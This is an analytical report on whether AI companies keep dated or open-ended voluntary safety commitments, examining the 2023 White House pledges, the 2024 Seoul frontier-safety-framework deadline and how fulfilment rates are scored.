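# Dated and open-ended safety commitments by AI companies: which set deadlines, and which were kept

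## What makes a commitment dated, and what counts as keeping it

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made many public promises about safety. They made some to governments, at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and wrote many more into their own policies. A company might promise to test a model before release, protect it from theft, or publish a report on its risks. Some of these promises have a calendar date, and many don't mention timing at all. Do companies keep the dated promises more often, and if so, is the date the reason?

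The question matters because nearly all of these promises are voluntary. A company that breaks one faces no penalty, and often nobody is assigned to check, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Outsiders can therefore hold a company only to what it wrote, which the company can later rewrite. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reported that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

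No study appears to have compared the outcomes of dated and open-ended AI safety commitments. This report therefore has to rely on individual cases, which can be compared only if "dated" and "kept" mean the same thing in each.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Many of the promises appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will test their most capable models for severe risks and what they will do about the results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first example that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. Companies use different titles for them, such as Anthropic's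 Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company accepts that it needs stronger protections. In the version of its framework current in 2025, Anthropic set one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company tests each new model against the threshold. If the model crosses it, the company tightens security around the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy) and adds safeguards against misuse. If it cannot do so adequately, it holds the model back. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting development in eight, and some statement of when or how often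 to test in nine.

How firm these commitments are depends on their wording. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. They complain that companies use phrases so vague, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", that readers often cannot tell whether a commitment has been kept. This vagueness now matters legally too, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues add that nobody yet knows what would legally count as a violation.

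### Which statements count

In this report, a commitment is a public statement by a company that it will do something, whatever the statement's wording or legal force. This broad definition is close to the one used in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traces how companies rewrite their frameworks. *Silent Revision* counts statements of any strength and ranks their wording in four levels. The strongest level includes "must", "will" and a plain present tense ("we test every model"), followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend".

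Researchers in other fields count more strictly. *The fulfillment of parties' election pledges* (Thomson, 2016) compares twelve countries using only pledges detailed enough to test after the election. University of Toronto coders who grade governments on their G7 and G20 summit promises discard general aspirations and anything too imprecise to measure, following the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). Excluding vague promises makes sense for calculating a clean fulfilment rate, but it would undermine a comparison of dated and undated promises, because vague promises are a large part of the comparison group.

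The generous definition groups together statements that companies would like to keep separate. AI Lab Watch, a project that scores AI companies on safety, argues that companies should explain their plans for various situations but distinguish those plans from binding commitments. A fair comparison has to record both whether a commitment is dated and where it falls on Zhu's ladder. For example, "We aim to finish by October" is dated but on the second rung, while "we will always test our models" is undated but on the top rung.

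### Four kinds of time term

| Time term | When it falls due | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Dated | On a calendar date, or after a fixed period from a known date | "We will publish our testing methods by 30 June 2027." |
| Recurring | Again and again, at a stated interval | "We will report on the risks of our models every six months." |
| Event-triggered | When something happens, such as a release or a model reaching a stated ability | "Before releasing a model that can break into well-defended networks, we will have outsiders test its safeguards." |
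| Open-ended | At no stated time | "We will invest in research on how models reason." |

Some real promises are harder to classify, such as "we will publish the final policy within three months of a draft". If the draft is public, the commitment is dated, because anyone can count three months from its release. If the draft has not appeared, the commitment is event-triggered and becomes dated on the day the draft comes out. If the company keeps the draft internal, outsiders can't tell when the three months began.

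A commitment to act "by the time we reach the next level" is event-triggered because it contains no date. The company runs the tests that decide whether a model has reached the level, so it also controls when the commitment falls due. A good reason to accept this is that people disagree about how close dangerous abilities are. AI Lab Watch argues that conditional commitments let a company promise a response to warning signs without settling that disagreement first. A calendar date could fall years too early or, worse, some months after the dangerous model exists.

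Recurring commitments are hard to count. If a company promises a report every six months and delivers five of the six due over three years, it can be counted as having kept five instalments or as having broken a single promise. Companies also commonly combine an interval with a trigger. Naver's 2024 framework set a goal of evaluating its systems quarterly, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. A company can also lengthen the interval. Microsoft originally promised an explicit discussion every six months of how to improve its framework, but Zhu found that the 2026 version changed this to at least every twelve months, so an eleven-month gap that would have broken the original promise is now allowed.

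Phrases like "soon" and "in the coming months" create an expectation, but they set no date after which the company is late, so commitments that use them are open-ended.

### What can happen to a commitment

On any given day, a commitment has one of these outcomes:

- Kept on time: the company did what it promised by the original date, or when the trigger occurred.
- Kept late: the company did it, but after that point.
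- Partly kept: the company did some of it, or did something weaker than it promised.
- Deadline moved: the company replaced the date with a later one, before or after the original passed.
- Withdrawn: the company dropped the commitment.
- Missed: the time came and went, and the company neither acted nor changed its promise.
- Not yet due: the date has not arrived or the trigger has not occurred.
- Cannot be checked: outsiders lack the evidence, or the wording gives them no test to apply.

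A company that moves a deadline and then meets the new one has kept the commitment late, because lateness is measured from the original date. Otherwise a company could avoid being late just by postponing its deadline.

Some cases still need judgement. Elon Musk's company xAI released a draft framework in February 2025, when the Seoul promise to publish one fell due, and a fuller version in August. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the draft consisted largely of placeholders and the company was six months late. The reasonable reading is that xAI partly kept the promise in February and kept it late, in August. It still did better than six other Seoul signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, which METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists as having published no framework.

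Another problem is that vague wording lets a company comply with a commitment while doing little. Companies promised the White House that they would give outsiders incentives to report flaws in their systems. Google, Microsoft and Meta set up reward schemes, but these excluded important problems such as ways to get around a model's safeguards. As the commitment was worded, it still has to count as kept. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher behind AI Lab Watch, concedes that even a scheme with such gaps "arguably complies with the commitment".

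A company's silence is harder to score than weak compliance. Wang and colleagues gave a company zero wherever they found no adequate public evidence, while acknowledging that it might have kept the promise privately. They chose this rule partly to reward disclosure, but it also gives the same score to a missed commitment and one that outsiders cannot check. These two cases differ most where companies have a legitimate reason for secrecy, as with the details of how they guard their models.

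An open-ended promise usually ends up in that last category. Suppose a company promises to invest in safety research and five years later has published very little. It can say that the work continues. No day ever came on which it had to be finished, so no observation contradicts the promise. (A flat prohibition is the exception: one breach is enough to show that a company has broken "we will never sell user data".)

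People who score political promises avoid this problem by using a deadline from outside the promise. PolitiFact's fact-checkers label a president's campaign promises "In the Works" or "Stalled" during the term, then rate each one "Promise Kept", "Compromise" or "Promise Broken" when it ends, according to the National Press Club Journalism Institute's *How PolitiFact uses the MAGA-Meter to monitor presidential campaign promises* (2025). They judge outcomes, not intentions, so PolitiFact's *The Obameter*, which covers 533 promises by Barack Obama, counts a pledge blocked by Congress as broken. The Toronto coders use the next summit as the default deadline for an undated promise. For a promise that runs over several years, they expect an equal share each year: if governments promise in 2020 to raise $100 billion by 2025, the first year's share is $20 billion. AI companies have no elections or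 annual summits at which their promises lapse. An outsider could impose a cut-off of, say, two years, but the company could rightly object that it never agreed to it.

### The denominator

The fulfilment rate is the share of commitments that a company has kept, and it means little unless we know which commitments are in the denominator. Suppose a company has made ten dated promises. It has kept six on time and moved two others, whose original dates have passed, to dates still in the future. The last two were always due next year.

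The six promises kept are 60% of all ten, 75% of the eight originally due by now, and 100% of the six whose current dates have passed. All three figures are correct, so a company and its critics could truthfully cite different ones.

The 100% figure is unreliable because a company that postpones every promise it is about to miss will always score 100%. The 60% figure is too low because it counts promises that are not yet due as failures, so a company could lower its score just by making new ones. The 75% figure is the most useful for judging whether companies keep to their dates, because it includes moved deadlines in the total and leaves out promises that are not yet due.

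Even this figure depends on what counts as one promise. If one of the six kept promises was to publish test results on biology, hacking and autonomy, a scorer could count it as three. The company would then have kept eight of ten due promises, or 80%, without changing its conduct. Zhu estimated how often companies fail to identify changes when they describe their own revisions. Under the stricter of two standards, the estimate was fifteen percentage points lower when the unit was a section of the document instead of a single commitment.

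### Two explanations for a difference

If companies do turn out to keep dated promises more often than open-ended ones, one explanation is that having a date makes them follow through. Managers plan around the date and assign people to the work, journalists know when to ask about it, and missing it is more embarrassing than making slow progress. If this explanation is right, a company that added dates to its vaguer promises would keep more of them.

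The rival explanation is selection, in which companies put dates on work they already expect to finish. They set a publication date for a report that is three-quarters written, but say only "we will continue to explore" about an unsolved research problem. Dates would then predict success without causing it, and adding more of them would mostly produce more missed dates. Wang and colleagues raise a closely related difficulty, that a company can keep a commitment without changing what it does, when they ask companies to disclose whether they acted differently than they would have without the commitment.

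Both explanations can be partly true, but they lead to different expectations. If selection is the main explanation, companies should mostly keep dates for things they directly control, such as publishing a document or appointing an official, and miss dates for results they cannot guarantee, such as safeguards that withstand expert attack. A company has less chance to pick an easy date when someone else sets it, so if companies keep those dates about as often as the ones they choose themselves for similar work, that favours the causal explanation.

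The best statistical evidence on dates and promises comes from governments. *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, by Kirton and Rapson, analysed 5,407 assessments of how individual G20 members had complied with 277 summit commitments made between 2008 and 2018. Commitments with a specific date had 15.12% lower compliance than those without one, after controls for the year, members' GDP and several features of the summit and the text. The difference should have gone the other way if dates spurred governments on, or if leaders dated only the easy promises. Kirton and Rapson interpret the result to mean that a date makes compliance more difficult. A date may also make failure easier to see, so that scorers pass an undated promise because of some activity but mark down a dated one for the same amount.

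That result calls for caution, because the whole model explained only about 7% of the variation in compliance, and Kirton and Rapson warn against reading the effects as definitely causal. They also found 12.33% higher compliance where leaders had used more strongly binding words, so a comparison of AI promises that ignored wording could attribute to a date an effect that came from a word like "will". How far off the date is also seems to matter. The Global Solutions Initiative, a policy network that advises the G20, reports that multi-year timetables in particular are associated with low compliance. A promise to publish a report by next quarter and a promise to have secure systems by 2030 are both dated, but the G20 record gives no reason to expect the same compliance with each.

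## The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI safety. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. None of the eight commitments has a calendar deadline, so they show how companies treat open-ended safety promises.

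### The text and its time terms

The White House's three-page July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains two phrases that could be read as setting a timeframe. The companies are making the commitments "immediately" and intend them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force.

"Immediately" describes when the companies made the promises, not when they would carry them out. The White House announcement used a slightly stronger verb, saying the companies had chosen to "undertake" the commitments immediately, but even that can't be a deadline for every commitment. One is to develop a way of marking AI-generated images and audio. It covers only systems introduced after the company has developed such a method, so nobody expected the method to exist when the commitments were made.

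The other phrase defines when a company may stop following the commitments, but only loosely, because the text doesn't specify who decides whether a regulation is similar enough, or whether a state or foreign law would count.

The actual time terms are in the individual commitments. The table sorts them into the four kinds defined earlier. The sorting is this report's own, and the scores, which are explained below, are from Wang and colleagues.

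| Commitment | Time term | Points awarded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models for dangerous abilities, internally and with outside experts | Event-triggered: each major release in scope | 17 of 48 | 35.4% |
| 2. Share information about risks with companies and governments | Open-ended | 34 of 64 | 53.1% |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Open-ended | 11 of 48 | 22.9% |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Open-ended | 11 of 32 | 34.4% |
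| 5. Let users tell whether audio or images are AI-generated | Open-ended until the company has a tool, then event-triggered | 59 of 64 | 92.2% |
| 6. Publish reports on what models can and cannot do, and on test results | Event-triggered: each significant release in scope | 72 of 112 | 64.3% |
| 7. Prioritise research on risks to society | Open-ended | 35 of 64 | 54.7% |
| 8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | Open-ended | 17 of 48 | 35.4% |

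Only the first and sixth commitments clearly fall due at a particular moment, when a company releases a major new model. The company decides which releases are major and when they happen. The text also doesn't specify when a report is due relative to the release, which became a problem when Google published its report on a 2025 model after releasing the model. In the preamble, companies accept a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", but the numbered commitment on reports doesn't require publication before release.

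Some of the open-ended commitments could easily have had deadlines. Joining a forum for sharing safety practices is a single act, and so is opening a reward scheme for people who find flaws. One would expect "advancing AI safety research" to have no deadline. Since the companies left the easy tasks open-ended along with the hard ones, they were not reserving deadlines for tasks they expected to finish, which makes this list a useful comparison group.

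### Which models triggered the duties

The July commitments had a narrow scope. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of what a new model had to surpass. On the day of signing, then, no publicly available model triggered a duty to test or report. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine likewise concluded in its advisory *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found it notable that the announcement explicitly targeted frontier models.

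The word "current" could refer to July 2023 or to the day a model is released. Suppose that in 2025 a company released a model that was better than GPT-4 but weaker than a rival's newest one. The company owed tests and a report under the first reading, but neither under the second. The second reading gives duties only to the industry leader, so a company that stayed one step behind could release powerful models for years without owing tests or a report. The list of examples seems to favour the July 2023 reading but does not settle the question.

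The September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, written for the eight new signatories, changed the scope to models more powerful than the most advanced model the same company has produced. A company behind the frontier, such as Cohere or Stability AI, would therefore have to report on its next flagship even if OpenAI had a much better model. The September text leaves unclear whether the new scope also applies to the first seven companies.

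The new trigger still excludes a smaller model that is less capable than the company's best, even if it is the first the company has released to the public. A company that builds no frontier models may never trigger the duties, and Palantir, one of the eight, appears to be such a company.

The September text was also softer in places, with qualifications that were not in the July version. Companies would pay attention to the listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons, "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and would share information in ways consistent with their contractual obligations.

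### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

The fullest check of these promises is the study by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, which the previous section drew on for its scoring rule. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text. For instance, they split the commitment to test models into three indicators: whether the company tests internally, whether it brings in outside experts, and whether the tests cover all the listed risks. Scoring 16 companies on all 30 indicators took 480 judgements.

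Wang and colleagues used only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and journalism. They searched by hand and used an AI search tool to find further documents. Two of them independently scored all 480 items and agreed on 363, or 75.6%; all four then discussed the rest. Since about half of the final scores were ones, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The agreement rate is respectable, but two careful readers with the same rubric still disagreed on roughly one item in four about whether a company had done what it promised. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments and to uneven documentation.

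Companies scored 53.3% on average, with a median of 50.0%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. These figures are from the results section of the conference version, published in October 2025. Other versions and abstracts give the average as 52% or 54%. The point counts in the table above come from the longer version, whose item-by-item scores add up to 256 of 480, or 53.3%.

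The discrepancy over the security of model weights is larger. The average for that commitment is 17% in the conference paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. Palantir's score seems to explain the whole difference. The scorers gave the company all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it was not a frontier developer. Without those points the total is 8 of 48, or 16.7%; with them it is 11 of 48, or 22.9%. The lower figure better reflects what companies had shown they were doing.

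Default points also explain the high score of 92.2% for marking AI-generated content. Anthropic and Nvidia received full marks because their scored models produced no images or audio to watermark. Among the eight companies whose models did, Wang and colleagues put the average at 83.9%, still the highest of any commitment. Many of those companies follow a shared industry standard for recording where a file came from, but Apple scored zero.

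A promise whose trigger has not occurred is not yet due and should be left out when calculating the share of promises kept. The study did not treat such cases consistently. It did not penalize Palantir on protecting model weights but gave it a zero on testing models, although the same reason would seem to excuse both.

### Release-triggered and open-ended commitments compared

The item-by-item scores allow a rough comparison that Wang and colleagues did not make. Companies earned 89 of 160 possible points (55.6%) on the two release-triggered commitments, testing and reporting, and 167 of 320 (52.2%) on the other six. If we leave out watermarking because of its default points, they earned 108 of 256 (42.2%) on the remaining five, about 13 percentage points less than on the release-triggered commitments.

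I would not read much into that lead, first because all of it comes from one commitment, reporting, which scored 64.3%. Testing has the same trigger but scored 35.4%, below the average for the five open-ended commitments.

Reporting also had an advantage unrelated to timing. Only published evidence counted, and the reporting commitment consisted entirely of publishing. The testing commitment also asks companies to disclose their procedures, but it mostly asks for the tests themselves, which a company can run without telling anyone. Two of the seven reporting indicators were almost automatic. All 16 companies described what their models could do, as any seller would, and 15 listed prohibited uses. Companies did much worse on the indicators closer to safety. Only five reported safety evaluations that met the standard, five reported the results of adversarial testing (attacks meant to expose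 a model's weaknesses), and seven reported on risks to society.

The sorting is also debatable. Protecting model weights could count as event-triggered, because the duty begins when a company has trained a model in scope. Moving that commitment to the triggered group would leave that group at 48.1% and the open-ended group, again excluding watermarking, at 46.6%. The gap is weak evidence because reclassifying one commitment shrinks it from 13 points to under two.

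The companies promised tests and reports for every major release, but Wang and colleagues scored only one flagship model per company, using the documentation available at the end of 2024. A report published on release day would earn the same point as one published three months later, so the scores don't show whether companies acted on time.

Which company made the commitments mattered more than the time term. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of the largest developers, averaged 74.4%, while other companies averaged 40.7%. Part of that gap is circular, because membership itself earned points for sharing information. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the September group. Both groups had at least 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues doubt that extra time explains the difference. They suspect that the commitments fitted the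 first group's existing business better.

### What the scores leave out

Scoring missing evidence as zero was probably harsh on some companies. Adobe tests its image generator Firefly internally, but received no point because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Salesforce considered the fourth commitment met by its scheme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but the scorers disagreed because Salesforce had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems.

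Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, whatever else the company was doing, because they found no better test in the text of the commitments. They question whether promises this broad mean anything.

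The list contains no dated promises, which is the more serious limit on comparing dated promises with undated ones. The 53.3% therefore covers only undated promises, and a figure for deadlines from another policy would not be directly comparable. If a company met 75% of its deadlines there, that would be the share of promises it kept on time, whereas 53.3% is the share of indicators for which two readers found enough documents.

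Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a transparency report six months after making commitments, listing what they did about each one and whether they would have done it anyway. The report would have been due in January 2024 for the first seven signatories and in March for the September group. The proposal is modest because it sets a deadline for reporting on the work but none for the work itself. But a company controls whether it writes a report, and a missing report is easy to notice.

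Although the companies had no such deadline, Wang and colleagues found that eight of the 16 had published material on their conduct under the commitments or otherwise discussed it. Google gave an update in 2023 and Salesforce gave one in the autumn of 2024, according to FedScoop, a news outlet covering government technology.

Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that matched each of its commitments to its actions. In March 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the White House commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's site, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, replied that it still intended to honour them. The text of the commitments set no end date, so outsiders had only his statement as evidence that they were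 still in force.

### The one-year checks

Journalists at Transformer had reviewed the commitments earlier, on their first anniversary in July 2024. They found that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk named in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

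The same article shows that a commitment tied to a model's release can go wrong even when the company does the work before the release. A company that chooses the release date also chooses how much time the safety tests get. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in one week, and a whistleblower told the Washington Post that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

Some of these findings are hard to reconcile with the later scores. Transformer reported that OpenAI's reward scheme excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on that commitment, saying it had expanded the scheme to include them. The scheme may have changed between the two checks, or the assessors may have read it differently.

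Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories about their commitments, and all but Inflection answered. Wang and colleagues summarise her as finding decent evidence of testing, watermarking and safety research, but less of information sharing, rewards for outsiders and public reporting. Her findings on public reporting are bleaker than their score of 64.3%, which makes sense if one excludes the points they gave for describing what a product can do.

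### The Brennan Center and the election accord

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked companies what they had done to meet their commitments. It asked those that had signed both the White House commitments and a newer pledge, the AI Elections Accord, to respond to each numbered commitment in both. Amazon's reply (Schrantz, 2025) described testing, industry partnerships and watermarks in general terms but did not address the commitments one by one.

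Google's reply, in the same published collection of emails, did go through the White House commitments, but it oddly cited newer promises as evidence that it had kept two of them. It listed signing the Seoul commitments of 2024 under the commitment to share information about risks, and the election accord under the one on AI-generated content.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated only the accord that companies signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. The 27 firms that eventually took part promised, among other things, to detect and label deceptive AI-generated election content and to be open with the public about their efforts. Across three opportunities to report, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments.

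That figure measures what companies reported, not what they did. A company "addressed" a commitment by saying something about it to the Brennan Center, to a senator or on the accord's own website, and the reviewers accepted these accounts as true. Reporting nothing counted against a company, as it did in Wang and colleagues' study. According to the methods appendix of the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had submitted no report.

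Unlike the White House list, the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* was limited to a single year, as its title shows. The end date gave outsiders a natural time to take stock, but the accord did not list what companies should have finished by then. Just Security, a law and policy journal, criticized it for lacking concrete benchmarks, and the Brennan Center often could not tell whether a company had kept its promises. Fewer than half of the signatories filed a progress report on the accord's website, although openness with the public was one of their eight promises.

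## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and their February 2025 deadline

On 21 May 2024, ten months after the White House announcement, the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The summit followed one on AI safety that Britain had hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. This time the companies accepted a deadline, with each agreeing to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held on 10 and 11 February 2025. Nine did so on time. xAI published a draft during the summit and a fuller version six months later, IBM and Samsung published something similar to a framework, and the other four appear to have published nothing.

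In the same document, the companies also made undated promises about thresholds, safeguards, investment and openness. The Seoul commitments therefore include both dated and undated promises that the same companies made on the same day, which the White House list does not.

### One date among many promises

The companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) promised to develop their most advanced models responsibly and to demonstrate this by publishing a framework focused on severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has a copy of the full text.

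That phrase contains no calendar date, and none had been set in May 2024. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, placed the summit only in "early 2025". Strictly, the promise began as an event-triggered commitment and became a dated one when France set the days. By January 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), a paper on how to improve such frameworks, could give the deadline as 10–11 February.

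The Seoul deadline was tied to the French summit, which no signatory could postpone the way it could postpone a model release. The companies presumably had some say over the text before signing, but they could not each choose a convenient date. The same deadline applied to Anthropic, which already had a framework, and to Samsung, which did not. This makes Seoul a better test of whether dates matter than a deadline that a company sets for itself.

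The rest of the text has eight numbered paragraphs. Companies promised to:

- assess the risks of their models, including before deployment (I);
- set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable (II);
- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds (III);
- set out what they would do if a model crossed one, up to not developing or deploying it at all (IV);
- "continually invest" in their ability to do all this (V);
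- follow through, with staff and resources assigned to the work (VI);
- be open with the public about how they were doing it (VII);
- explain what part outsiders play in checking them (VIII).

Paragraph I is partly event-triggered, because one of its assessments is due before a model is deployed. The other paragraphs set no timing of their own. The companies also affirmed a list of "current best practices" that matches the eight White House commitments almost item for item. So companies such as Mistral AI and xAI, which had never signed the White House commitments, took on most of them, still without dates.

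The deadline may also apply to some of the undated duties. Paragraphs II to IV mostly require a company to write things down, and a framework is the obvious place to write them. The UK government evidently read the promise this way, since it announced that companies would release their thresholds before the French summit. On that reading, a company that published a framework without thresholds in February 2025 missed the deadline. On a narrower reading, it met the deadline but left a separate, undated promise unfulfilled. Much of the disagreement over how many companies complied comes from these two readings. The deadline can't be extended to paragraphs V to VII in the same way, because investment, follow-through and openness are ongoing.

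### Permission to change approach

The companies also said that, because the science is still developing, their approaches to meeting the eight paragraphs "may evolve in the future". If that happens, they "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates".

A clause like this was probably unavoidable, because in 2024 nobody knew which tests would measure danger well, and a company bound to its first guess would have had to keep running obsolete tests. But the clause makes it hard to tell when a company has broken an undated promise. According to Axios, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development. All four had agreed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. A company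 that drops a pause and explains why has still complied if the pause was part of its "approach", but not if the pause was the commitment itself.

The duty to give reasons also has no time limit, but it is easier to check. Anthropic gave its reasons when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Microsoft appended a change log to both the 2025 and 2026 versions of its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Other companies have been less careful. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They add that, without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

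The clause covers how companies approach the eight paragraphs and does not mention the deadline. A company could revise its thresholds and give its reasons, but it had no equivalent way to postpone the framework. The framework was the hardest of the companies' Seoul promises to redefine later.

### Who had published by the summit

The table covers the original 16 signatories. The dates for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come from *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which reviewed the frameworks that existed then. For the other companies, the table uses their own documents and the lists that METR published in March and December 2025. Several of the February documents show only the month and are listed as on time.

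| Company | First framework | Against the February 2025 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | On time, before Seoul |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | On time, before Seoul |
| Google | May 2024 | On time, the same month as Seoul |
| Naver | 2024 | On time |
| Amazon | February 2025 | On time |
| Cohere | February 2025 | On time |
| G42 | February 2025 | On time |
| Meta | February 2025 | On time |
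| Microsoft | February 2025 | On time |
| xAI | Draft on 10 February 2025, fuller version on 20 August 2025 | Partly kept, then kept late |
| IBM | Similar document by March 2025 | Partly kept |
| Samsung Electronics | Similar document by March 2025 | Partly kept |
| Inflection AI | None found | Missed |
| Mistral AI | None found | Missed |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None found | Missed |
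| Zhipu AI | None found | Missed |

IBM and Samsung are hard to classify. METR leaves them out of its list but mentions in a footnote that both published "similar documents" in response to Seoul. "Partly kept" seems fairer than "on time", because METR, which introduced the idea of these policies, does not count either document as one. If anything a company calls a framework counted, both would belong in the on-time group, provided they published before the summit.

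Nine of the 16 companies, or 56%, published a framework on time. Including xAI's late version raises the share that eventually published one to 62.5%. But the deadline can't have prompted the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* treats Google too as already having one, since it counts 13 other companies that still had to produce theirs. Six of those 13 met the deadline, and that 46% rate is a better measure of what the deadline achieved.

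The deadline seems to have had some effect. The companies had almost nine months, and five of those six published in the last few weeks, as did xAI with its draft. Amazon's file name includes "final-2-9", which suggests the document was finished on the Sunday before the summit opened. Companies publishing for their own reasons would be unlikely to have published so close together. Some also named Seoul as the reason. Microsoft traces its framework's "genesis" to the commitments, and Amazon describes its own as consistent with its endorsement of them.

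The bunching shows that the deadline affected when companies published, but not that it made them publish. Some of the six might have produced a framework later in 2025 anyway, as more of their competitors had one and lawmakers began to ask for them. Magic, a small Californian developer, published its policy in July 2024 without having promised any government that it would. Still, if companies had only been putting dates on work they already expected to finish, more frameworks would probably have appeared in the summer and autumn of 2024, and fewer in the week of the deadline.

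Every organisation listed in the Seoul commitments promised, without any condition, to publish a safety framework, including the four companies that published none. Those four could argue that the promise did not really concern them, because the text's references to models cover only frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A company well behind OpenAI might conclude that it had no severe risks to write about. That argument works for the duty to test a model but not for the duty to publish. The companies did not treat publication as conditional at the time. In the UK government announcement, Inflection looked forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" in France.

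Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes Chinese rules that already require providers of many public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024, including a promise to assess models before making them public. The rules deal mainly with content and ordinary security, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require frontier safety policies as well. The domestic promises may help explain why a Chinese company would see little need for a framework written for a summit in Paris, but they don't replace what Zhipu agreed to in Seoul.

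### Why "twelve published" misleads

Most accounts of Seoul correctly give a figure of twelve published frameworks, but that figure includes frameworks from two groups of companies that took on the deadline at very different times.

On Friday 7 February 2025, three days before the summit, four more companies signed: NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, spotted their names in an updated British document, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the addition on that day. With frameworks due on Monday, a company signing that late either had one ready or did not take the deadline literally. Magic had already had its policy for seven months. NVIDIA had published its policy by the time METR made its list in March. MiniMax and 01.ai, both Chinese, were still missing from that list in December.

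METR reports that 16 companies signed at Seoul, that four joined later, and that twelve have published frameworks. That is 60% of all 20 signatories. The twelve include Magic and NVIDIA, which joined later, so ten of the original 16, or 62.5%, have published. Dividing METR's twelve by 16 gives 75%, but this wrongly counts the two later signatories in the original group. Counting IBM's and Samsung's documents as frameworks also gives 75% for the original group, but with a different twelve companies.

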